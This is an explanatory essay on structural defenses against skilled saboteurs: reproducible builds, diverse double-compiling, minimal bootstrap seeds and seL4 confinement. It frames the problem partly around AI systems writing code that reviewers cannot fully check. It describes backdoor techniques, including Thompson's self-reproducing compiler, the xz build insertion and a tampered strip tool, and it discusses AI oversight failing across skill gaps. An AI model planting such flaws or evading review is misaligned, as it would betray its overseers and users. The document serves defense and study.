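# Structural defenses against saboteurs who are more skilled than their reviewers

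## Why inspection fails when the designer is more skilled than the inspector

In computer security, a structural defense limits sabotage through the way people make, check or run an artifact, without relying on a reviewer to notice the flaw. The artifact may be a program, a chip, a mathematical proof or a trained AI model. Its designer may be a person, a company or an AI system.

Most organizations rely mainly on inspection. Reviewers read the code or circuit diagram, run some tests and send back what looks wrong. This catches a useful share of honest mistakes. It does much worse against deliberate flaws, and it can fail completely when the designer who plants them is far more skilled than the people and tools checking the work. This difference in ability is the skill gap.

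Source code is the text that programmers write and read. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a binary, the sequence of machine instructions that a processor executes. A specification is a precise statement of what an artifact must and must not do. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint.

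A planted flaw can look identical to an innocent bug. Russ Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* distinguishes attacks, where someone writes code with nefarious intent, from vulnerabilities that come from honest mistakes. In 2014 researchers discovered that OpenSSL, a library that secures much of the web's traffic, would answer a certain malformed message by sending back pieces of the server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. The cause was an ordinary coding error, but a saboteur could have written the same lines and, if caught, claimed they were a mistake.

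Saboteurs can also make a flaw that ordinary testing will almost never trigger. A 1974 US Air Force review of the Multics operating system described how a small change to a harmless-looking function would let an attacker read or write any part of the system's core memory, but only on one very unlikely input. Fifty years later, someone used the same approach in a real attack, hiding a backdoor in xz, a compression project whose code was loaded into the remote-login program on some Linux systems. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were using more processor time than usual.

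### The reviewer's asymmetry

A reviewer has to check the whole artifact, while a saboteur needs only one place that the reviewer will miss. Ross Anderson illustrated this with rough numbers in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Suppose a large program contains 1,000,000 bugs, each of which appears on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours of testing. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who can test for 10,000,000 hours will find thousands, but probably not that one. Anderson puts the defender's chance of having found it after a year at 10 percent, but the rates he states give about 1 percent, which strengthens his point.

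The bugs Anderson describes are accidents, so attackers and defenders both have to search for them. A designer who plants a flaw doesn't have to search for it and can choose what kind of flaw it is.

Suppose a reviewer catches a flaw of type *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and type *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of honest mistakes. The reviewer's average catch rate on honest mistakes, which a manager would see in a quality report, is the sum of *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ over all types. A saboteur who knows the *p*ᵢ will choose the type with the lowest one, so the chance of catching the sabotage is only the minimum of the *p*ᵢ.

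*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) provides realistic detection rates from an experiment in which 146 people, most of them working software developers, reviewed a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the change contained an SQL injection, a textbook flaw that lets an outsider enter database commands through an input field. The other 66 reviewed a version that failed to reject negative numbers where they would benefit the user. Neither flaw takes specialist knowledge to spot. Reviewers found the SQL injection in 52 of 80 cases (65 percent) and the missing number check in 14 of 66 (21 percent).

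If honest programmers made both mistakes equally often, reviewers would catch 43 percent of them. A saboteur would plant the number flaw and have a 21 percent chance of being caught. Training every reviewer to catch every SQL injection would raise the average catch rate to 61 percent but would not change the saboteur's risk.

Reviewers can get better. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) found in *Less is More* that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the code. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained one and let them look again, which is a clearer hint than real reviewers usually get. Only 7 of the 52 people who had missed the number flaw then found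 it.

More reviewers also help, up to a point. If each of *n* reviewers independently catches a flaw with probability *p*, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.21, three reviewers catch the flaw about half the time and ten catch it about 91 percent of the time. But at *p* = 0.001, ten reviewers catch it about 1 percent of the time, and at *p* = 0 no number of reviewers is enough. A designer of roughly the reviewers' ability has to choose flaws they might recognize, but a much better designer can look for kinds of flaw they have never heard of. For those flaws, *p* is close to zero and the reviewers' errors are far from independent.

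Reviewers can choose at random where to look, so that a saboteur can't predict it. One model in *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) covers a similar problem, in which the attacker sees how likely each target is to be protected and strikes the one with the lowest probability. If all places are equally valuable, a review team's best response to such an attacker is to spread its attention evenly and at random, so that no place is weaker than the rest. The saboteur then gains no advantage from knowing the team's habits, but the team has no more time to review than before. If it can study 10,000 lines closely out of a million, it has a 1 percent chance of looking at any given line, and it must also understand what that line does.

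*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how the skill gap affects oversight, using games in which weaker AI systems try to oversee stronger ones. It measures ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. At a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game and 10.0 percent of the time in a game about backdoors in code, which is the game closest to the situation here. The rates fell further as the overseen systems became stronger. These estimates come from curves fitted to games between models of early 2025, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than the exact figures.

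### Limiting a flaw without finding it

In *The worst truism in information security*, Alex Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. Gaynor argues that defenders win whenever an attack takes more resources than it is worth. Several measures increase the resources an attack needs without finding or removing any vulnerabilities. One is privilege separation, dividing a system into parts and giving each part only the access it needs. If a program that converts image files cannot access the network or any other files, a backdoor in it can steal little and cannot send what it steals anywhere.

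Detection depends on someone or something recognizing the flaw, so it becomes less useful as the designer's skill advantage over the inspector grows. A structural defense is meant to work even if nobody recognizes the flaw. Privilege separation does this by making flaws harmless. Other structural defenses make some flaws impossible to express, or let a mechanical comparison reveal tampering.

David Khachaturov (2026), in *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, gives an example of making a flaw impossible. If a programmer records the state of a network connection as two yes-or-no values, "connected" and "connecting", a faulty program could set both to yes. If the programmer instead defines a single value with exactly three options (disconnected, connecting, connected), no program that compiles can contain the contradictory state. Khachaturov ranks constraints from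 least to most dependable: code review, testing, type systems such as the one in this example, and formal proof. Even a proof shows only that the code matches its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

Gaynor's argument is weaker when the designer is very capable, because it depends on estimating how much effort an attack would take. Gaynor warns that anyone who plans for amateurs and meets a state intelligence service is in trouble. A superhuman designer would be an even harder case, and nobody has much experience estimating how much effort an attack would take for one.

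### Where sabotage can enter

Sabotage can enter an artifact at four points: the specification, the design, the build or manufacture, and the operation. Cox's history has examples of each.

A flaw in a specification is perhaps the hardest to notice, since everyone who follows the specification faithfully reproduces the flaw. The network-equipment maker Juniper used a random-number generator that was easy to backdoor because of what Cox describes as something like an algorithmic supply chain attack by the US National Security Agency. Intruders later sabotaged the same product's design in 2012 by changing some constants in Juniper's source code, which let them decrypt customers' private traffic through its devices.

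An attack at the build stage can leave the source code clean. In 2015 researchers found that attackers had been offering Chinese developers a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps, which added malicious code to every iPhone app it built. Decades earlier, Ken Thompson had shown that a compiler can also insert such a backdoor into later versions of itself. For chips, the corresponding risk lies with the foundry, the factory that makes them from a finished layout. During operation, the last and longest stage, someone may change the system's settings, feed it the input that triggers a hidden backdoor, or send it a false update. The Multics reviewers already worried about updates that would arrive on forged stationery.

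### A dishonest builder and a dishonest designer

Engineers developed many structural defenses to protect an honest designer from a dishonest builder or factory. These defenses assume that the original source code or circuit design is good and that any sabotage happens afterwards, so the design can serve as a trustworthy reference. For example, if a program's build process gives identical results every time, anyone can rebuild the program from its source and compare the result with the distributed binary. If the two differ, somebody has tampered.

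If the designer is the saboteur, the reference used for comparison contains the flaw. An honest rebuild will reproduce the backdoor bit for bit, so it will match the reference. Likewise, an honest foundry will manufacture a malicious circuit exactly as designed.

In the xz attack, the attacker had taken control of the project and so held the designer's position. The Linux distribution Debian checked the packages it used against recorded hashes, so the attacker could not quietly alter an existing release and published a new one instead. Cox judges that the check made the attack harder but did not prevent it. The lines that set off the attack during the build appeared only in the packaged release, not in the project's public source repository, so comparing the two could have exposed them. A more skilled designer might have avoided that discrepancy by writing source code that does the damage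 and still reads as sensible engineering.

### Why the question is current

AI systems now produce much of the software at the companies that build them. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions at Anthropic, its developer, in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the company's stock-market prospectus. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code had reached 75 percent, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that human developers review this code afterwards. AI is also taking on work closer to design. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

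The volume of code alone strains inspection. Europa Press reports that the average daily amount of code per Anthropic engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Although lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, they are a fair measure of how much a reviewer has to read. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, acknowledges that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. The company already has Claude check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, such a check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a real help, but it would have missed the other two thirds, even though these bugs were presumably accidental.

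The skill gap already exists in some narrow tasks, too. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. By April 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview model was making that code about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This result shows why *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. This result is not evidence that Claude sabotages its work.

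People who work on these problems disagree about how much structural defenses can achieve. Advocates of reproducible builds want anyone to be able to rebuild software from readable source and check that the result is identical. Others would shrink the part of a system that everyone has to trust and confine the rest, so that a flaw outside the core can do little harm. Supporters of formal proof would require the designer to supply a proof with the artifact, because a small program can check a proof that no reviewer could have found. Some chip engineers would divide manufacture among several companies so that none of them knows enough to insert a useful backdoor. Advocates of redundancy argue that several versions written separately are unlikely to contain the same flaw, so a disagreement between them would reveal sabotage. Another group tries to remove flaws without locating them, which matters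 especially for trained AI models, where a designer can plant backdoors that no practical test will detect. The most pessimistic expect all these defenses to fail if the skill gap is large enough, because each still relies on a specification, a checker, a piece of hardware or a person that a sufficiently superior designer could get around.

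## Rebuilding software from sources that people can read

Most people who run open-source software download a binary that someone else built, and they have no easy way to check that it came from the published source code. Some people argue that software deserves trust only when anyone can regenerate it, bit for bit, from source that people can read. Users then don't have to trust the builder, because if a saboteur tampered with the build, nobody else could reproduce the binary.

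### Backdoors that survive recompilation

This view developed partly in answer to an attack that first appeared in the US Air Force's review of Multics, *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974). Karger and Schell noted that a backdoor in a program's binary is invisible to anyone reading the source, but disappears when somebody recompiles the program. They then described a backdoor that would survive even a complete recompilation of the system. The Multics programmers had written most of the system's core in the language PL/I, and the PL/I compiler was also written in PL/I. An attacker could change the compiler's binary so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled part of the core, and added the same change whenever it compiled a new copy of the compiler. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks,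 which a foreign agent could easily afford.

Karger and Schell tested how far a planted change could travel, though they did not build such a compiler. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recalled putting a harmless trap door into the Multics development system at MIT, which the manufacturer, Honeywell, then shipped to the Pentagon. Their earlier report contained a hint, but nobody found the trap door until about a year after the report came out, when an audit at a General Motors site turned it up because it gave an odd error.

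Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built a C compiler that inserted backdoors that did not appear in its source code, and explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He first changed the compiler's source so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program would also accept a password he knew. Anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He then compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler and restored the original source. After that, a person could read every line of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong, yet rebuilding both from that source with the installed compiler would reproduce both backdoors.

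Accounts differ on whether anyone caught Thompson's compiler backdoor. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson used it against another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. A set of notes titled *Trusting Trust* reports instead that someone there noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally stopped the backdoor from copying itself while fixing the problem. If the second account is right, the discovery depended on a mistake in Thompson's code that a more careful attacker would not have made.

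### Comparing independent builds

The simplest way to expose a tampered build is for several people to build the same source and compare the results. This works only if honest builds produce identical bits. A build is reproducible, by the usual definition, if anyone with the same source, environment and instructions can recreate the output exactly (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*).

Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. A build tool may stamp the current date into its output, pack files in whatever order the disk returns them, or record the name of the folder it ran in. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, sorted 422 issues that developers had documented by November 2023. Timestamps accounted for 30 percent of them, randomness (including random file order) for 17 percent and folder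 paths for 16 percent. A malicious difference is easy to overlook among so many harmless ones. Developers remove the harmless differences by making their tools sort file lists, use relative paths and take the date from a fixed setting instead of the clock.

Once a build is reproducible, checking it requires no judgment about code. When Debian, a large Linux distribution, builds a package, its servers record the version of each tool they used. An independent rebuilder is a server that reads this record, sets up the same environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the file that Debian distributes. Comparing hashes is usually enough. The equipment can be modest. Drexel and colleagues used a refurbished PC to do the building in their rebuilder for Arch Linux, another distribution.

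This check is unusually strong against a skilled attacker because a single honest rebuilder can expose a tampered build, however well the change is hidden. Adding reviewers, by contrast, does little good if none of them can recognize the flaw. Even the ability to forge hashes would not protect the attacker, since rebuilders can compare the files directly. Advocates have in mind cases like the attack on the software company SolarWinds. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the attackers planted a program that watched for the compiler and rewrote a source file during the build, so the shipped binary no longer matched the company's code repository. If the build had been reproducible, a second build on a clean machine would have revealed the difference.

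In May 2026 Debian's *bits from the release team* announced a new reproducibility rule for "testing", the collection of packages that becomes the next release. Debian's software now blocks any new package that the rebuilders cannot reproduce, and any existing package that used to be reproducible but no longer is. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. In a follow-up message, Debian (2026) invited maintainers to request exceptions if they need them.

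On May 9, 2026, Levsen reported that rebuilders could reproduce 97.2 percent of the next release's packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs, leaving 512 source packages that they could not reproduce. The rate was 98.3 percent for packages that run on any type of processor, and between 91 and 92 percent on two less common types of processor. For security updates to the current release, the rate on 64-bit PCs was lower, at 82.7 percent, although rebuilders failed to reproduce only 15 source packages.

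In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) tested whether such rates are possible on a larger scale, using nixpkgs, the package collection behind the Linux distribution NixOS. They ran 709,816 package builds from 17 snapshots of the collection, taken between 2017 and 2023, and compared each result with the binary that the project had distributed at the time. More than 99 percent of the packages still built. The share that came out identical ranged from 69 to 91 percent and tended to rise, except for a sharp dip in June 2020. The dip was caused by a harmless update to pip, Python's package installer, which briefly disabled the check for nearly all Python packages by cutting the share that were reproducible to 6 percent.

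The reasons the remaining packages differ are less clear. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann found a build date in 14.8 percent of the mismatches they analyzed, and with all four of their automatic tests they could explain only 19.7 percent. Most of the rest are probably not the result of tampering. But a saboteur who can choose which package to tamper with will choose one that never matches, because nobody can tell tampering from the usual differences without studying them in detail.

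A high rate of reproducible builds also protects nobody unless people's computers use the results to decide what to install. According to the nixpkgs study, this would require independent builders that publish signed hashes, and package managers that check a download against those hashes before installing it. With few exceptions, this infrastructure did not exist when the study came out. Debian had five or six independent rebuilders in May 2026, and Levsen urged the audience to set up more instead of relying on Levsen's own. Some software collections are further behind. In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Cannon (2026) pointed out in August that the main index of Python packages still had no defined way to do reproducible builds.

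### Checking a compiler with an unrelated compiler

Comparing builds does not detect Thompson's attack if every rebuilder uses the same backdoored compiler, because they will all produce the same malicious binary and report a match. Wheeler's dissertation develops a way around this problem, called diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler worked out its assumptions, proved that it works if they hold, and tested it on real compilers.

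Suppose the suspect is a compiler binary *A*. Its developers say that they produced it by compiling the source *s* with an earlier copy of the same compiler. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the binary that results from compiling *s* with compiler *X*. The test then goes as follows:

1. Compile *s* with *A* itself and check that the result is identical to *A*. If it isn't, the tester doesn't yet know enough about how the developers built *A*. A backdoored compiler can pass this step, so passing it proves little.
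2. Compile *s* with an unrelated compiler *T*. Call the result *B*₁ = c(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*₁. Call the result *B*₂ = c(*s*, *B*₁).
4. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit for bit.

*B*₁ and *A* will normally look very different because *T* and *A* translate source into machine code in different ways. The test compares *A* with *B*₂, the binary that *B*₁ produces from *s*, so this difference does not affect the result, though people often raise it as an objection. If *T* has translated *s* correctly, *B*₁ does exactly what *s* says, and so does an honest *A*, so the two must give the same output for the same input. An honest *A* compiles *s* into a copy of itself, so *B*₂ must also be a copy of *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's backdoor, it includes code that does not come from *s*. *B*₂ will lack that code, and the comparison will fail.

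Some developers build their compiler with a different or older one, called its parent. In that case the tester compiles the parent's source in step 2 and the suspect compiler's source in step 3.

The method rests on three main assumptions:

- *T* must be able to compile the source correctly, including any nonstandard language features that the source uses.
- The compiler that the source describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input.
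- *T*, the computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files must contain nothing that would change this particular result.

The third assumption allows *T* to be slow, and even malicious in other ways, as long as it does not interfere with this test. A formally verified compiler would be a good choice, even if it produces code too slow for everyday use.

Wheeler checked the reasoning with an automated theorem prover. One proof shows that if the assumptions hold and *B*₂ equals *A*, then *A* does what its source code specifies. Another shows that, with some further conditions, a compiler that has not been tampered with will always match. The second proof matters in practice because without it, a mismatch might also occur with an untampered compiler.

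Wheeler then tried the method on TinyCC (a small C compiler), a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and GCC (a very large compiler widely used in industry). The corrupted compiler failed the comparison, and the other three matched. However, TinyCC matched only after Wheeler dealt with a defect in how it handled certain 8-bit values, and GCC matched only after many failed attempts. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may have an innocent cause.

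The defender can choose *T* after the attack. Wheeler argues in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that this fundamentally changes the attacker's task. The attacker must have subverted both the original compiler and every compiler that defenders use to test it, and a defender can even write a new one. Separately written programs can still share mistakes, but this test requires only that *T* does not help preserve the backdoor. A superhuman designer might make *T* do so if it had written most of the compilers in use. Testers would then want a compiler from before the designer existed, or one simple enough for a person to write.

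### Starting from a seed that people can read

Diverse double-compiling checks an existing compiler. Another approach is to avoid starting from an unexplained compiler. Every Linux distribution needs some ready-made programs, called its bootstrap seed, to build the first of its own. The seed for the distribution Guix used to be about 250 MB of binaries. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* calls inspecting that much machine code "next to impossible".

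The Guix developers reduced this seed in stages. By 2020 it consisted of a small C compiler called Mes, some supporting tools and a program that controls the first builds. In 2023 they replaced Mes and its tools with hex0, a program of 357 bytes (Janneke, 2023, *The Full-Source Bootstrap*). Hex0 reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips comments and writes out the bytes the digits represent. Its own source is a commented list of its 357 bytes, so a person with a processor manual can check what each one does.

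Hex0 builds a slightly more capable program, which builds another, and after several steps this produces a simple compiler for a C-like language. That compiler builds Mes, Mes builds TinyCC, and TinyCC makes it possible to build an old version of GCC. Newer versions of GCC follow, and then the rest of the system. More than 22,000 packages ultimately depend on Hex0, which is 357 bytes long.

The developers still take several things on trust. The program that controls the first builds, an interpreter for the programming language Scheme, is still a 25 MiB binary. That is only a tenth the size of the original seed but, unlike hex0, it is far too large for a person to read. The process also needs a running Linux kernel and a processor, and in 2023 it worked only on x86 machines, the family that includes most PCs. The chain also passes through decades-old GNU programs whose source people can read,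 but may not have.

Even so, a demonstration from July 2026 gives a strong reason to shrink the seed. Malka, Sharma and colleagues replaced one program in the NixOS seed with a tampered copy, without changing any source code or build instructions. The program was strip, which removes unneeded information from finished binaries and neither reads nor writes source code. The tampering still passed from each copy of strip to the next, much as Thompson's backdoor passed between compilers, and from strip into almost everything else. In a complete graphical installer, 3,790 of the 3,791 programs that a user can start from the command line displayed the harmless message that marked them as infected. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip. Every package still built, and the installer passed all of the distribution's own tests for it.

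This was a research prototype for one version of one distribution on one type of processor. A real attacker would first have to get the tampered program into the official seed, and other distributions may not use strip in the same way. But Malka, Sharma and colleagues found that another NixOS build tool also meets the conditions for carrying the attack, and that two more plausibly do.

Neither of the earlier checks would necessarily catch such an attack. Rebuilders who start from the same seed will reproduce the tampering exactly and report a match. Diverse double-compiling can also miss it if the tester changes the compiler but uses the same copy of strip on both sides of the comparison. Wheeler's proof still holds, because it assumes a trustworthy test environment, but that assumption extends to tools such as strip. Testers have to replace every tool that modifies the binary, or build them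 all from a seed they have good reason to trust.

### When the flaw is in the source

These methods establish only that a binary matches its source, so they will not catch a flaw that the designer wrote into the source. Wheeler gives a mild example. In 2016 people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not normally detect this, since a compiler that matches its own source will pass the test.

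The xz backdoor of 2024 needed both malicious code and build lines to insert it. The code was in the public repository, inside files that looked like compressed test data. The build lines, which appeared only in the packaged release, extracted the code and added it to the finished library.

Someone who rebuilt xz from the packaged release would have reproduced the backdoor and reported a match. A build from the public repository would have produced a clean library, but comparing the two is not straightforward, because legitimate releases also tend to contain generated files that are not in the repository. To make the comparison useful, developers have to make the packaging of source code reproducible as well as the build. Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum has announced debaudit, a service that checks whether Debian's source packages are themselves faithful.

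Strictly requiring readable source would have helped against the code hidden in xz's compressed test data. Nobody can review such data by reading it, so a cautious project could prevent its build from using any file that contains it. The xz build could not then have reached the malicious code, even with the attacker's extra instructions in place.

Both measures work because the attacker left something out of the readable source. If a more skilled designer had disguised the whole backdoor as ordinary C code, the repository, the release and the binary would all have matched. A designer could also exploit an accidental bug in a popular compiler by writing source that is correct as written but that the compiler translates into something harmful. Everyone who rebuilt the software with that compiler would get the same harmful result.

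Supporters of these methods do not dispute this. Levsen calls reproducible builds an important building block for secure supply chains, "nothing more, nothing less". They reply that these methods keep saboteurs from hiding changes in the build, which leaves only the source to review. Programmers already know how to review source, whereas hardly anyone can review a large binary. Wheeler similarly says that diverse double-compiling turns an intractable problem into normal review.

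The reply is convincing when the designer is honest and the builder may not be, but it is much less reassuring when the designer is the saboteur, because a large skill gap defeats "normal review". In the experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers reading ordinary source code caught a simple missing check only 21 percent of the time. A guarantee that the binary matched the source would not have helped them see it.

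That guarantee is still useful against a dishonest designer for two reasons. First, other defenses depend on it. A proof that source code is safe, for example, gives little assurance about a binary that may have come from different code. Second, the guarantee makes it harder to attack one victim in secret. Drexel and colleagues note that the developers of the Tor Browser, which hides its users' identities, adopted reproducible builds because they feared targeted attacks on those users. If everyone can check that their binary matches the public source, a designer who wants to sabotage one person has to put the flaw in the public source. It then stays on the public record, where reviewers with better tools may eventually find it, though possibly long after the designer has used it.

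## Trusting a small core and confining everything else

An honest rebuild doesn't remove a flaw in the source code, so many security engineers try to limit the damage the flaw can do. They think people don't need to trust most of a system if a small core controls what each part can read, change or send.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even if one of them was a spy who could write and run programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on the problem. The panel had little confidence in testing. "Tiger teams" of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, and Anderson noted that if a team ever failed to break in, this would show only that nobody knew how secure the system was.

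The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted actions (such as reading or writing) in the cells. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

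- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It checks every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson used Honeywell's GCOS III operating system to show how an ordinary system fell short. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system was running, even when the operating system was acting for that user. The operating system itself didn't qualify as the monitor either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

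The panel's third requirement leads to the general design principle of keeping the trusted computing base small. The trusted computing base is every part of a system whose failure could break its security, so a flaw anywhere else should do only limited harm.

### How a microkernel confines a program

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where code can bypass any protection. In Linux, the kernel includes file systems, network software and the drivers that operate hardware devices. A serious flaw in any of these can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A microkernel keeps only a few basic mechanisms in privileged mode and runs everything else as ordinary programs.

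Linux is about 3,000 times as large as the microkernel seL4. The June 2026 development version of Linux had about 32.4 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines (sk, *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*), while seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). This ratio overstates the practical difference, because much of Linux consists of drivers for hardware that a given computer doesn't have, and a system built on seL4 needs drivers too. But every driver that Linux loads into its kernel has full privileges.

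*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites an optimistic estimate of one bug per 2,000 lines of code. At that rate, Linux would contain about 16,000 bugs and a 12,000-line kernel about six.

seL4 confines programs in three main ways. First, each program has its own address space. When a program uses a memory address, the processor looks it up in a table that the kernel controls, which gives the matching location in physical memory. If the table has no entry for another program's memory, the first program has no address with which to reach it.

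Second, a program needs a capability for anything it uses. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. In seL4, a capability combines a reference to one object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel, with specific rights to it. The kernel stores all capabilities, and a program can only refer to the ones it holds, so it cannot forge one.

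Third, programs communicate through channels that the kernel controls. A program needs one capability to send messages on a channel and another to receive them. Two programs can also share a block of memory, but only if whoever configured the system gave both access.

seL4's developers have proved that no program can ever gain more access than the system's access policy allows, although seL4's *Verification* lists several things the proofs take for granted, including the hardware and the startup code. Small size alone gives much weaker assurance. Heiser points out that people have found critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems based on microkernels.

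Microkernels have been slow to spread. Early ones performed badly because programs had to exchange messages to get services that an ordinary kernel provides directly. Biggs and colleagues report that a message and its reply now typically take 500 to 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond. The larger obstacle today is that seL4 comes without file systems, networking or drivers, and building them takes rare expertise. Some newer operating systems based on seL4 include them.

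### A driver that cannot reach the keys

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes an seL4 design for a small drone that receives its commands by radio. One component passes data to and from the radio. A separate cryptography component holds the secret keys, checks that each command comes from the ground station, and forwards valid commands to the computer that flies the drone.

Suppose a saboteur wrote the radio component, which includes the network driver. The driver has capabilities only for the network device and for a channel to the cryptography component. It can drop, corrupt or invent packets, but the cryptography component will check each command's authenticity and reject any that were altered or invented.

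The driver cannot read the keys because they are in memory it has no address for. It can send the cryptography component a message requesting them, but a correctly written component will not reply with a key. The saboteur might also try to have the network device copy the keys, since many devices can access memory without going through the processor. Designers can block this with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach.

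If the goal is that only authorized commands reach the flight computer, the trusted computing base includes the kernel, the cryptography component and the hardware, but not the driver. If the goal is that commands arrive on time, it also includes the driver, because the driver can discard every packet.

Reviewers can work all this out from the list of capabilities, without reading the driver's code. Even if the driver's designer is far more skilled than they are, the driver cannot use a right it does not have, however clever the flaws hidden in it.

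### Giving attackers a foothold in a helicopter

The US military research agency DARPA tested this approach in its HACMS program, first on a quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. DARPA hired a "red team" of professional attackers. Fisher recalls in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they had the source code and design documents and even attended design meetings. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team compromised the original helicopter within an hour. The attackers could then have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

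Boeing's engineers then moved the software of the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and directs the flight computer, onto seL4. They divided the software into separate parts and rewrote the most critical ones. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that seL4 confined.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team spent six weeks attacking the new version without success. DARPA then gave the team full administrator rights in the part that ran the camera, but they could not break into any other part. In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight, with people on board. One attack came from a doctored USB stick, and another from camera software that tried to change the helicopter's route, as if the camera's supplier had sabotaged the software. The helicopter stayed on course.

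According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the attackers could still interrupt the quadcopter's camera but could not reach its flight controls or cryptography component. On the helicopter, false camera data could matter more, because the aircraft can use its camera to find a point on the ground and circle it, so the mission software checked the camera's data. By contrast, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes attackers who broke into the camera of a conventionally built quadcopter, overwrote the keys that protected the aircraft's communications, and flew it to their own base.

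These tests are good evidence that confinement can stop skilled people who know exactly how a system works. They do not show how much of the success was due to confinement, because the engineers had also rewritten a lot of code, including about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines. The foothold test comes closest to isolating the effect of confinement. In its final report, the red team described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack", but a superhuman attacker might find attacks they cannot resist.

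### How many Linux flaws a microkernel would have contained

Biggs and colleagues estimated what confinement would do for a general-purpose system. They examined all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated "critical" as of late 2017 and asked what each would have allowed in an imaginary operating system with all of Linux's functions, built on seL4. They judged the effect on an imaginary bug-free application that needed a network connection, file storage and a display. Two of the three researchers rated each flaw separately, assuming the worst outcome its description allowed, and the third settled disagreements. They had too little information to rate three of the flaws.

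| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by separating the components | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the kernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service, such as networking | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but could still expose or corrupt some of the application's data | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

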